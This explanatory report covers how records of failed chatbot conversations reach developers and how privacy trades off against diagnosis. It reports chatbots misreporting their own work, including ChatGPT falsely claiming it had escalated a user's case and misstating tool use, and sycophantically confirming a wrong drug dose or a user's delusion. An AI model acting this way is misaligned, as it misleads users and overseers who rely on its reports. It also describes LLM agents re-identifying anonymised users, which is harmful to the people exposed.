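# Sharing records of AI conversation failures while protecting users' privacy

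## How do records of failed AI conversations reach the people who can fix them?

A transcript is the full record of a conversation between a user and an AI model, along with the model's settings if the developer keeps them. Chatbot developers and outside researchers study transcripts to learn about failures (responses that are wrong, harmful or against the developer's own rules). But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, employers and debts, so a transcript can expose the user. Some developers remove names before anyone reads a transcript, some publish only counts, and some let a few approved staff read everything. These approaches differ in how well they protect the user and in how much diagnostic value they preserve, meaning how far a record still lets someone detect, reproduce, explain, count or fix the failure.

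### Anthropic's three bugs

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones, and began to investigate only late in the month, when they became more frequent and persisted. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced them to three separate bugs in the systems that serve the models to users.

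From 5 August, a routing fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spreads its load made this far worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Some users were affected more than others, because once one message had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during those weeks had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

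Meanwhile, a faulty configuration, live from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time) that did not belong in the sentence. Someone who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters halfway through the answer, or an obvious syntax error in a piece of code. The last bug was in a compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for Google's chips. It sometimes made the system drop the most likely next token. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on factors such as which operations ran just before it or whether debugging tools were on.

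None of Anthropic's usual checks caught this. The company runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers do spot checks, and it tries changes on a small group before releasing them to everyone. But Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so an evaluation that looks only at whether the task came out right can miss it. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

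Engineers could not freely open the bad conversations to investigate, because Anthropic's internal controls limit how and when they may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in the blog entry *17th September 2025*, highlighted the company's admission that this "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs".

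It is unclear how much the privacy rules delayed the fixes, because Anthropic gave no estimate and listed them as one cause among several. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who wrote on the forum Hacker News that he was more struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", the small automatic checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. Such tests don't require any user conversations. Transcripts would also have helped more with some bugs than with others. Thai characters in an English answer are an obvious error, but the wording of a conversation explained very little about the compiler bug, since the same words could succeed a moment later.

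Examples that users sent in themselves did help. On 9 September, in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports" that had helped it isolate the bugs. Reports about an older model, Claude Opus 3, fitted the compiler bug well enough that Anthropic withdrew the change from that model on 12 September. Its engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they withdrew the change there too as a precaution.

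Much the same thing happened in the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 26 March the company released a change meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its edits. Users saw repetition and odd choices. Neither the evaluations nor the staff's own use of the product reproduced the problem at first, partly because two unrelated changes hid it, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic credited the people who had used the tool's feedback command or posted reproducible examples online, saying they "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

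### The routes a transcript can take

Users most clearly choose to share a conversation when they send feedback. A user who presses the thumbs-down button in the Claude app, or types the bug-report command in Claude Code, sends the developer a conversation that engineers could otherwise read only under tight limits. The user picks that one conversation, though probably without rereading it to see what else it contains. But feedback includes only the failures that users noticed and were willing to show to a stranger. A person who got a confident wrong answer about a medicine may never find out that it was wrong, and a person who was asking about an affair has good reason not to report a failure.

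Developers also collect conversations in bulk to train later models. Users choose whether to allow this through a setting that covers everything they type from then on. Anthropic tells users that they can change the setting at any time, that it filters or obscures sensitive data, and that it leaves "incognito" chats out of training even when the setting is on. If a company turns such a setting on by default, a user who has never opened the menu has hardly made a choice. On a work account, the decision may not be the user's. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* makes business customers responsible for the personal data their people put into its commercial products, so the employer's rules apply to an employee's conversations.

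Software processes most of the data a developer collects, without any person seeing it. Human reviewers, who may be staff or outside contractors, read some of the conversations and grade the model's replies. The user's consent to this review usually depends on the same training setting, or on a line in a help page.

Automated scanning can cover far more conversations than people could read. Safety classifiers, programs that look for signs of misuse or danger, flag some of them, and Anthropic reserves the right to use flagged chats for safety work whatever the user's training setting. When staff need to read a chat to enforce the company's usage policy, Anthropic restricts access to designated members of its trust and safety team on a need-to-know basis. The company also runs a tool called Clio, which uses a model to summarise conversations and sort them into groups, so that analysts see descriptions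 of the groups and not the conversations. Anthropic says it shares a finding from Clio only if the finding reflects a meaningful diversity of users. However, a small number of authorised staff can link results from a separate safety version of Clio back to individual accounts. A person could therefore still end up reading a chat that was scanned automatically.

Outside researchers mostly provoke failures in their own accounts, then send the transcripts to the developer or publish them. The researcher has chosen to share the conversation, and because it was written as a test, it tends to contain little personal information. But such tests are a poor guide to what goes wrong in ordinary use, since researchers have to think of a failure before they can find it. Some researchers instead ask ordinary users to donate their chat histories. Donors choose whether to share, and the research team sees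 whatever they hand over. A court can also order a developer to preserve conversations or give them to the other side's lawyers. Users don't choose this and may never hear about it.

### Project Lily

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, is the most detailed account so far of human review at a large AI developer. Based on leaked internal documents and real prompts, it reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read what people type into ChatGPT, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies. Part of the work was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. That helps explain the interest in whole conversations, since a single flattering reply may look harmless and the pattern may show only over many turns.

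The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before a prompt reaches them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers can see, above the prompt, a summary of the user's "memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps between conversations. These sometimes show what the person has used the chatbot for before and roughly where they may live. According to the same article, a model called Privacy Filter removes the personal information. OpenAI warns on its page about the model that it can miss uncommon identifiers and can remove too little when it has little context. Neither report gives a rate, so it is not known how often personal details get through.

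Whether users agreed to this is disputed. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably do not imagine a contractor reading their chats. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that this happens, the company did not answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the story was published. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarises a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations are. European data protection law has its own rules on what a company must tell people, and when.

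Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human readers, as OpenAI does. According to Constantin, this applies to users who switch the setting on, and the company removes account identifiers first. Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that people review some saved chats. A year earlier, contractors working for Meta had described much weaker filtering. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they saw phone numbers and email addresses in the chats they read, and that two of them said they had seen selfies. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company deliberately limits the personal information contractors see, but that those on projects about personalising the AI may see some of it as part of the job.

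### The basic privacy terms

One invented example can illustrate all the terms. A man writes to a chatbot: "I'm Ewan Tulloch, harbour pilot in Norhaven. I take lithium. Can I have ibuprofen for my knee?" The chatbot replies that ibuprofen is fine. This is a dangerous failure because ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to a toxic level.

His full name is a *direct identifier* because it identifies one person by itself, as an email address or phone number would. His job, town and medicine are *quasi-identifiers*, which can identify him in combination. Thousands of people take lithium and thousands live in Norhaven, but the town may have only one harbour pilot who takes lithium, and anyone who knows him could tell that the record is his. Linking a nameless record to a person in this way is called *re-identification*.

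*Redaction* deletes details or replaces them with labels, so the message begins "I'm [NAME], harbour pilot in [PLACE]". *Rewriting* swaps the details for invented or vaguer ones, so the text still reads naturally: "I'm Peter Hale, a ferry captain in a coastal town." Both keep a record of the individual conversation.

With *aggregation*, the developer gives that up and publishes only descriptions and counts of groups, for instance that 412 conversations last month were about taking painkillers with prescription drugs. The developer usually also sets a *minimum group size*, so if only three people had asked, it would publish nothing about them. Even a count can expose someone, if a person who knows about the other 411 conversations works out from the total that there was one more. *Differential privacy* guards against this by adding a measured amount of randomness to whatever the developer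 publishes. The 412 might be published as 409 or 414, and the probability of any particular figure would be nearly the same whether or not Tulloch had asked his question.

Suppose the developer sets its filter cautiously, so that it also removes medicines as private health information. An engineer reading the transcript sees a man with a sore knee who takes [MEDICATION] and asks about ibuprofen, then a reply that would be right for most people, and can't tell that anything went wrong. Leaving in the word "lithium" would make the failure obvious, but it might also let a colleague from the port who came across the transcript recognize the man.

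Removing personal details does not always hinder the diagnosis. Tulloch's job and town have nothing to do with the drug interaction, so the developer could remove both. Almost everything about the user could also have been removed in the case of the stray Thai characters of August 2025. But if Tulloch had asked about the tides at Norhaven, the developer would have needed to know the town, and whoever sets up the filter has to do it before anyone knows which failure is in the conversation. The memory summary shown to OpenAI's contractors raises a similar problem. It is presumably included because ChatGPT draws on it when replying, so reviewers could not make sense of some of the stranger answers without it, but they may also learn from it which part of the world the user lives in.

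## What must a conversation record contain for a failure to be diagnosed?

An engineer may need only one line of a transcript to see that something went wrong, but may need the whole conversation to find out why. The diagnosis may also require things the user never saw, such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

In a constructed example, Marta Quill runs the only pharmacy in Skelby, a small town. One Friday evening she asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a four-year-old boy who weighs 16 kilograms and has a rare metabolic disease. The chatbot gives the right dose, 80 milligrams twice a day. Quill replies that the hospital's letter lists 160. The chatbot explains that 160 milligrams is the total for the day. She writes that she has been a pharmacist for 22 years and has the letter in front of her. The chatbot repeats its answer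 with more hedging. When she tells it for the third time that it is wrong, it apologises and confirms 160 milligrams twice a day, double the right dose.

### The six tasks

Quill has no reason to complain about the error, because the chatbot ended up agreeing with her. Software might still flag the conversation because it contains two different doses for one child. Someone who knows the medicine then has to confirm that the final dose is wrong, and they need the boy's weight to do that, because 160 milligrams twice a day could be right for a bigger child.

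Engineers next try to reproduce the failure, usually by *replay*, which means giving a model the same earlier turns and sampling a new response. If the model gives in again, they can look for the cause. It may have deferred to Quill's job or to the letter, or it may give in to anyone who contradicts it three times. It may also have had bad information, such as an outdated dosing page that its search tool found. Engineers also need to know how often this happens, because a developer will treat a failure that occurs in one in ten such conversations differently from one that occurs in one in ten thousand. After a fix, they have to check that the new version holds firm here but still admits its mistakes.

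| Task | What the record nearly always needs | What it sometimes needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | The reply, or the user's reaction to it | Earlier turns, if the fault is a pattern; tool outputs, if the reply misreports them |
| Confirming it | Exact wording of the question and the reply | Earlier turns; the date, if the right answer changes over time; the system prompt, if the reply may have broken the developer's rules |
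| Reproducing it | Exact wording, earlier turns, system prompt, model version | Stored memory, tool outputs, the date |
| Finding its cause | Everything that reproducing it took, plus the date, to compare with the developer's log of changes | Gaps between messages; which servers handled the request |
| Estimating its frequency | A fair sample of conversations, each with its model version and date | Exact wording, earlier turns and tool outputs, until someone has labelled each conversation |
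| Checking a fix | The record that reproduced the failure, and the new model version | A fresh sample of ordinary conversations, to catch side effects |

The trouble with Claude Code in the spring of 2026 was hard to diagnose without the version, the system prompt and the date. Besides the bug that kept erasing Claude's reasoning, InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes two deliberate changes that made the tool worse. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, which it reversed on 7 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of Claude's messages. Wider tests later showed that this line reduced quality by about 3%, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

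Each change affected different users at different times, so people who complained about the same tool were often describing different faults. An engineer could not have identified the fault from a user's complaint alone. For instance, the clue to the erased reasoning was a long gap between two messages.

Most of this information is harmless to keep because, like a version number, it doesn't identify anyone. An exact time might identify Quill to someone who knows when she was at her keyboard, but a developer could drop the clock time and keep the date and the gaps between messages.

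### How many replays are enough

A model picks its words partly at random, so the same conversation can produce a good reply on one attempt and a bad one on the next. An engineer who replays Quill's conversation once and gets the right dose learns very little.

Suppose the model gives in with probability *p* on each replay, and the replays are independent. The chance that *n* replays all miss the failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the engineer needs

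1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

If a failure occurs 30% of the time, it takes 9 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 10% it takes 29, and at 1% it takes 299. The same calculation applies to checking a fix. Nine replays without the failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%, while 299 make a rate above 1% unlikely.

All this assumes that the replay recreates the original conditions. If the model gave in because of a note in its stored memory, and the record omits that memory, 10,000 replays may not reproduce the failure. Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug was hard to catch for a similar reason.

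Replay also leaves the older model's earlier replies unchanged, so it tests whether a new model would give in to Quill's third objection after the older model had wavered at her second. The new model might not have wavered, and Quill might then have stopped arguing. Testing that would require a live user or another model playing one.

### Deployment Simulation

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI replays conversations on a far larger scale to predict how the model will fail. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, delete everything after each message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A second model grades the reply for 20 kinds of failure. After the release, the researchers run the same grader over real conversations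 with the new model and compare the failure rates with those from the replays.

They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with three earlier GPT-5 models. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and any conversation with an attached file, so Quill's case would not have been in the sample if she had uploaded a photo of the hospital's letter.

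Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as harassment, help with violence, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly cover dishonesty, such as inventing search results or claiming to be working in the background. To judge these nine, the grader also reads the model's private reasoning, because one category covers claims that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates they are false, which can't be detected from the visible reply.

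The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were fairly good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate what its tools had done in 198 replies per 100,000. The actual figure was 207, up from 65 for the previous model. In 13 cases, the rate of some harmful content changed by at least half between models. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused earlier models to fail.

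But for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one. The researchers had also revised these forecasts after the release, though before they looked at the results. They expected "calculator hacking", in which the model does a sum with its browser tool but behaves as though it had run a search, in 1.7 replies per 100,000. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high.

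To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its live replies. The users and the model were the same, so any difference had to come from the way OpenAI ran the replay. Such differences caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The text of old conversations was therefore good enough for predicting new ones, and the weak point was reproducing the rest of the live system, particularly tools whose answers change from day to day.

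Replaying a session is harder with AI agents, which may call hundreds of tools in a single session. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, using another model to simulate the tool outputs, and asked a judge model to tell the replays from the real sessions. At first the judge mistook the replay for the real session only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood that day, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of some live services. A realistic replay of an agent may therefore require a copy of everything the user was working on, which is much more to ask of a customer than a chat log.

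Software removed account-linked identifiers and other identifying details before the team used the conversations, and OpenAI reports only aggregate results. Williams and colleagues do not report what share of these details the software missed. They did not test whether removing details changed the model's replies. Any such change would be mixed in with the other differences between replay and live use.

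OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Recognising a new kind of failure also takes more than one example. OpenAI assumed that its audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. It calculated that, in 700,000 conversations, it could count on seeing a behaviour ten times only if it occurs at least once in about 35,000 replies.

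A frequency also depends on whether one counts users or messages. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to an article from Santa Clara University. To calculate the share of users, an analyst has to know which messages came from the same person. Replacing each account number with a random code, rather than deleting it, would preserve that information.

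### Looking for failures through the user's mood

A grader with a list of 20 failures will find only those 20. To look for others, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, and then judge whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

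Many of the failures she describes became visible only in later turns. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and it looked fine until the user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. Another user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background but could not. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, and the user asked it to stop.

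The method works less well when the user is content. Sheahan considers herself lucky to have found one conversation in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, probably as part of a romance scam. The search picked it up only because the message itself was full of distress. It might well miss Quill's conversation, because she is irritated for a few minutes and then her mood improves when the chatbot fails by giving her what she wanted.

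### Why excerpts fall short

Sharing only the last question and the reply is the easiest way to protect a user, but it often leaves out part of the request. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 8,133 English conversations with at least two user messages, 670 from a commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public research dataset. It searched the users' messages for nine kinds of detail, including budgets, places, deadlines and corrections. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of those in PRISM, at least one kind of detail appeared earlier but was missing from the user's final message. In conversations with five or more user messages, the share was more than 70% in both collections.

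Picking a better excerpt would not always help. Among conversations that contained any of these details, 32% of the commercial ones and 25% of those in PRISM had no single message with every kind.

These figures are rough. Tannenbaum, who works at the AI-search company Aiso, found the details by matching keywords, and some of them may no longer have mattered by the end of the conversation. He did not rerun any questions, so he cannot say how often the missing details would have changed the answer. Still, two of his nine kinds of detail are the user's location and who the user is or what they need the answer for, and a cautious privacy filter would probably remove both.

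Some failures consist entirely of repetition. Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours in 2025 talking to ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole exchange of more than a million words. Adler describes in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) how Brooks eventually realised what was happening and confronted the chatbot. ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it had no means of doing.

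Even the full transcript did not show whether ChatGPT had the ability it claimed. ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler, who had spent four years at OpenAI, wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left, and he had to ask the company. To confirm the failure, he needed to know which tools the model had, which a record of the system's settings would have shown.

ChatGPT also assured Brooks more than fifty times that his discovery was real, according to a review of such cases by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. A reviewer who saw only one of these assurances might put it down to an over-friendly chatbot, but giving more than fifty, each in answer to Brooks asking whether he was being misled, is a much more serious failure. Adler ran OpenAI's published classifiers on the conversation, and Futurism reports that more than 85% of the messages he tested showed "unwavering agreement" with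 Brooks.

Brooks sent excerpts to OpenAI's support staff, who replied with generic advice, some of it about personalisation settings. The excerpts alone don't explain this response, since he had also described the harm in detail and nobody passed the case on to the safety team.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026), a larger study, supports the same conclusion. It uses 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A model labelled each message for 28 kinds of behaviour, and the study then examined the order in which these occurred. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the conversation continued more than twice as long as after other messages. When a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next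 three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These are correlations, and a person already attached to a chatbot would presumably both express romantic interest and keep talking.

Another team could repeat this analysis without the text of the conversations, because it needs only the labels and their order. But they would have to trust the labels, since checking them requires the text. When two of the researchers read all 133 messages that the model had labeled as violent thoughts, they agreed with only 82 of the labels.

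Several of the same researchers then replayed such transcripts. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave current models 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from real conversations by 18 people. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. When the same excerpts included 350 more messages from earlier in the conversation, the rate rose to 41.1%. Replaying only the last 20 messages would therefore have underestimated how often the models failed.

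The researchers also replayed the conversations with GPT-4o, which had written at least 64% of the original replies. It showed delusion-related behaviour in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% of the originals. Part of the gap arises because the researchers picked these stretches for the chatbot's bad behaviour, so new replies would usually be better. They also suspect that the original conversations involved system prompts, stored memories or model versions that were missing from their records. They did not know which model had written 26% of the original replies.

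Before sharing the short stretches under a data use agreement, the team used software to replace names and other identifiers, and eight researchers then checked the text by hand for anything the software had missed. The team judged that it could not reliably remove identifiers from the longer histories, so it did not share them. Outside researchers therefore cannot check the extra 350 messages that made the failure worse.

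### Which of Quill's details matter

Quill's conversation is short enough to go through detail by detail.

| Detail | Could it identify someone? | Could it have caused the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Her name | Yes, by itself | Very unlikely |
| Skelby, and hers being its only pharmacy | Yes, it points to one business | Very unlikely |
| Her job and 22 years' experience | Yes, together with the town | Yes, if the model defers to experts |
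| The boy's disease | Yes, he may be the only patient for miles | Yes, if the model knows little about it |
| His age and weight | Yes, together with the disease | Yes, since the dose depends on his weight |
| The hospital's letter | Yes, if she names the hospital | Yes, as the apparent authority for 160 |
| Her three objections | Hardly | Yes, and they are the likeliest cause |
| Notes in stored memory | Yes, depending on what they contain | Yes, for example a note that she dislikes caution |
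| Search results | Sometimes, if they are local | Yes, if a page was out of date |
| Model version and system prompt | No | Yes |

The developer can delete her name and the town with little risk, and keep the objections and the model version. Her job, the disease, the boy's age and weight, and the letter are harder to handle, because each could both identify someone and explain the failure. The boy may be the most exposed, since he never used the chatbot and his family does not know he is in the record.

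Engineers can find out which of these details matter by changing one at a time and replaying the conversation, much as programmers shorten an input that crashes a program. They might change the pharmacist to a parent, or the rare disease to asthma with a suitable medicine and dose. Suppose the model gives in on 30% of replays of the original. If a change made no difference, nine replays in a row without the failure would happen only about 4% of the time, so that result is decent evidence that the detail mattered. Testing five details this way takes 45 replays. If the model gives in on only 1% of replays, it takes about 1,500. Even then, the engineers could miss a failure that needs two details together, such as an expert asking about a rare disease.

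Only someone who has the original can run this test. If an outside researcher replays a version without the job and the disease 50 times and never sees the failure, they can't tell whether the developer has fixed the model or deleted the cause from the record.

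## How easily can someone be identified from a chat log with the names removed?

Deleting Marta Quill's name and town from her transcript protects her only if nobody can identify her from the rest. Researchers have known for about twenty years that people can sometimes be identified this way. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' search histories without their names, and journalists soon identified one user from her searches. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that film ratings Netflix had released without names could also identify people. They linked ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, and needed only a handful of films per person.

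That work took expertise and a lot of manual checking. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents (models that can run code or search the web by themselves) can now do it from plain instructions. In the Netflix test, an agent was given a few of one person's ratings, slightly altered, and asked to find that person's record among 1,000. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the 2008 method. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did worse than the 2008 method, at 53.3%. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time.

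The AOL test was closer to identifying someone from a chat log, because the agent had to read free text and had no list of candidates. It read 40 of the old search histories and named 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers had picked these 40 because each contained repeated searches related to the same places, jobs or interests, so the rate for typical histories is probably far below one in four.

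Language models have mainly lowered the cost of identifying someone from a chat log. The 2008 method worked on ratings and dates in a table, but a chat log is prose, and until recently a person had to read it, decide which remarks mattered and look them up one by one. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that models rely on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. But few people would pay an investigator to spend hours on a stranger's chat, while a model can do the work in minutes for a few dollars.

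### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals about how they use AI. The interviewees were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic had redacted some details.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the interviews with the 125 scientists, whom the interviewer had asked to describe a recent research project. In 24 of the interviews, the scientist mentioned at least one publication. An agent with web search reported a very confident match for seven of these, and Li accepted six after checking each by hand. The seventh project was probably still under review, so it may become identifiable once the paper comes out. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

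The six matches are to publications, and only some identify one person for certain. A thesis has a single author, so a match to one identifies the interviewee. A match to a paper with five authors leaves five candidates, although other details in the interview may narrow that down.

Some of the scientists had admitted doubting their technical skills, and others had implicitly criticized their colleagues. Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release and suggested withdrawing the interviews, at least temporarily. The company replied that participants had agreed to have the raw transcripts published, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description and, as of 8 January 2026, had done nothing further.

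Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on the transcripts of 33 of the same 125 scientists, those who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers judged nine names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. They stress that they can't be sure, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the interviewees.

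In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the test to all 1,250 interviews. Because an agent may give a different answer each time, they generally counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four attempts. Agents named a specific person at least once for 72 interviews, and 42 of those names met this standard. A different approach produced one more match, for a total of 43, or 3.4% of the interviews. Scientists had the highest match rate, while only three of the 125 creative workers were matched.

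### Recall and precision

To measure how accurate these attacks are, researchers need to test them on people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then tested whether their software could match each LinkedIn profile to the right account.

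*Recall* is the share of all the people in the test whom the software matches correctly, and *precision* is the share of its proposed matches that are right. An attacker can raise precision by accepting only the surest matches, but will then miss more people. With 1,000 accounts to choose from, the software reached 68.3% recall at 90% precision. An attacker looking for 1,000 people would then get about 683 correct matches, 76 wrong ones and no answer for the remaining 241. With 89,000 accounts, recall fell only to 55.2%. A version of the Netflix method adapted to the same data reached 0.1%.

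These people are probably easier to find than most, as the researchers acknowledge, since they had never tried to hide. The test also guaranteed that everyone had an account to find, whereas many chatbot users have little about themselves online. Suppose a share *π* of the people in a set of transcripts are findable at all. The software names a share *r* of them correctly and a share *w* of them wrongly, and for a share *f* of the unfindable people it names somebody anyway. Then

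precision = *πr* / (*πr* + *πw* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose, using invented but plausible values, that someone trying to identify users correctly names 55% of those who are findable (*r*), wrongly names 6% of them (*w*), and puts a name to 1% of those who aren't findable (*f*). If everyone is findable, precision, the share of names that are correct, is 90%. If only one person in 100 is findable, precision drops to 34%, so about two out of three names are wrong.

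An attacker could accept only the surest matches. Lermen and colleagues estimated how well this would work on Reddit users, whose comment histories they split into an earlier and a later half for software to match. If only one user in 10,000 had a match, the software could still identify about 9% of the users who had one, with 90% of its identifications correct. So the most recognisable people remain at risk even in a large dataset where almost no one has a match.

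### What remains in a chat history

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how much a model can infer about users it cannot name. They analysed complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also stated their age, gender and country.

Before any filtering, 34.5% of the 1.24 million donated messages contained personal information. The study defined this broadly, counting even a remark about blocking adverts in a web browser as a disclosure about the user's habits. About a quarter of these messages concerned work or education, while only 2% contained what the study classed as personal identifiers. A filter that removes only names and numbers would therefore leave most of this information in place.

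Zaman and Garimella then removed every message that software had flagged as explicitly stating details such as the user's age, gender or religion. They asked Llama 3.3, an open model made by Meta, to guess three traits from the remaining messages. The last column below shows the score for always guessing the most common answer among the donors.

| Trait | Correct guesses by the model | Always guessing the commonest answer |
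|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% |

The result for country is impressive, but less so than it looks, because Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, which makes their country easy to guess, and the paper doesn't make clear whether place names stayed in the text. For gender, the model did only ten points better than a program that answers "male" every time.

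Its mistakes also followed patterns. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It correctly identified the country of 95% of the Indians but only 53% of the Pakistanis, and 113 of its roughly 200 wrong answers about country were the United States or Britain. In its explanations, it often treated technical questions as evidence that someone was a man, fluent English as evidence that they were American, and an interest in modern software as evidence that they were young.

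These errors matter for diagnosing failures as well as for privacy. A researcher without data on users' gender might have a model guess it to check whether a failure affects women more than men. Guesses like these would misclassify nearly half of the women as men.

Zaman and Garimella gave the model whole histories, while a failure report usually contains one conversation. When they gave it only the first 5% of each history, it still got 59% of the countries and 73% of the genders right. But the average history had roughly a thousand messages, so 5% is dozens of messages, far more than most single chats contain.

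In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues studied single conversations that people had shared through public links and that search engines and web archives had picked up. They used a model to look for private information in what the users wrote. Of 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, 8.1% contained private information. The model rated about three quarters of the privacy problems it found as low-risk, such as a detail that would identify nobody by itself. It rated 2,231 as high-risk or critical, including passwords, health records and bank details.

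That 8.1% can't be compared with the 34.5% of messages in the donated histories, because Mollaeefar and colleagues counted a much narrower range of disclosures. Three privacy experts also checked 200 conversations by hand, and the results from the researchers' detection model matched the experts' majority verdict on 77.5%. The model missed 31 of the 100 conversations in which the experts saw a problem, often because it overlooked a job or an employer. It also flagged too many harmless mentions of cities. The researchers consider their figure a minimum, since people presumably share the chats they think are fit to be seen.

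### Three different harms

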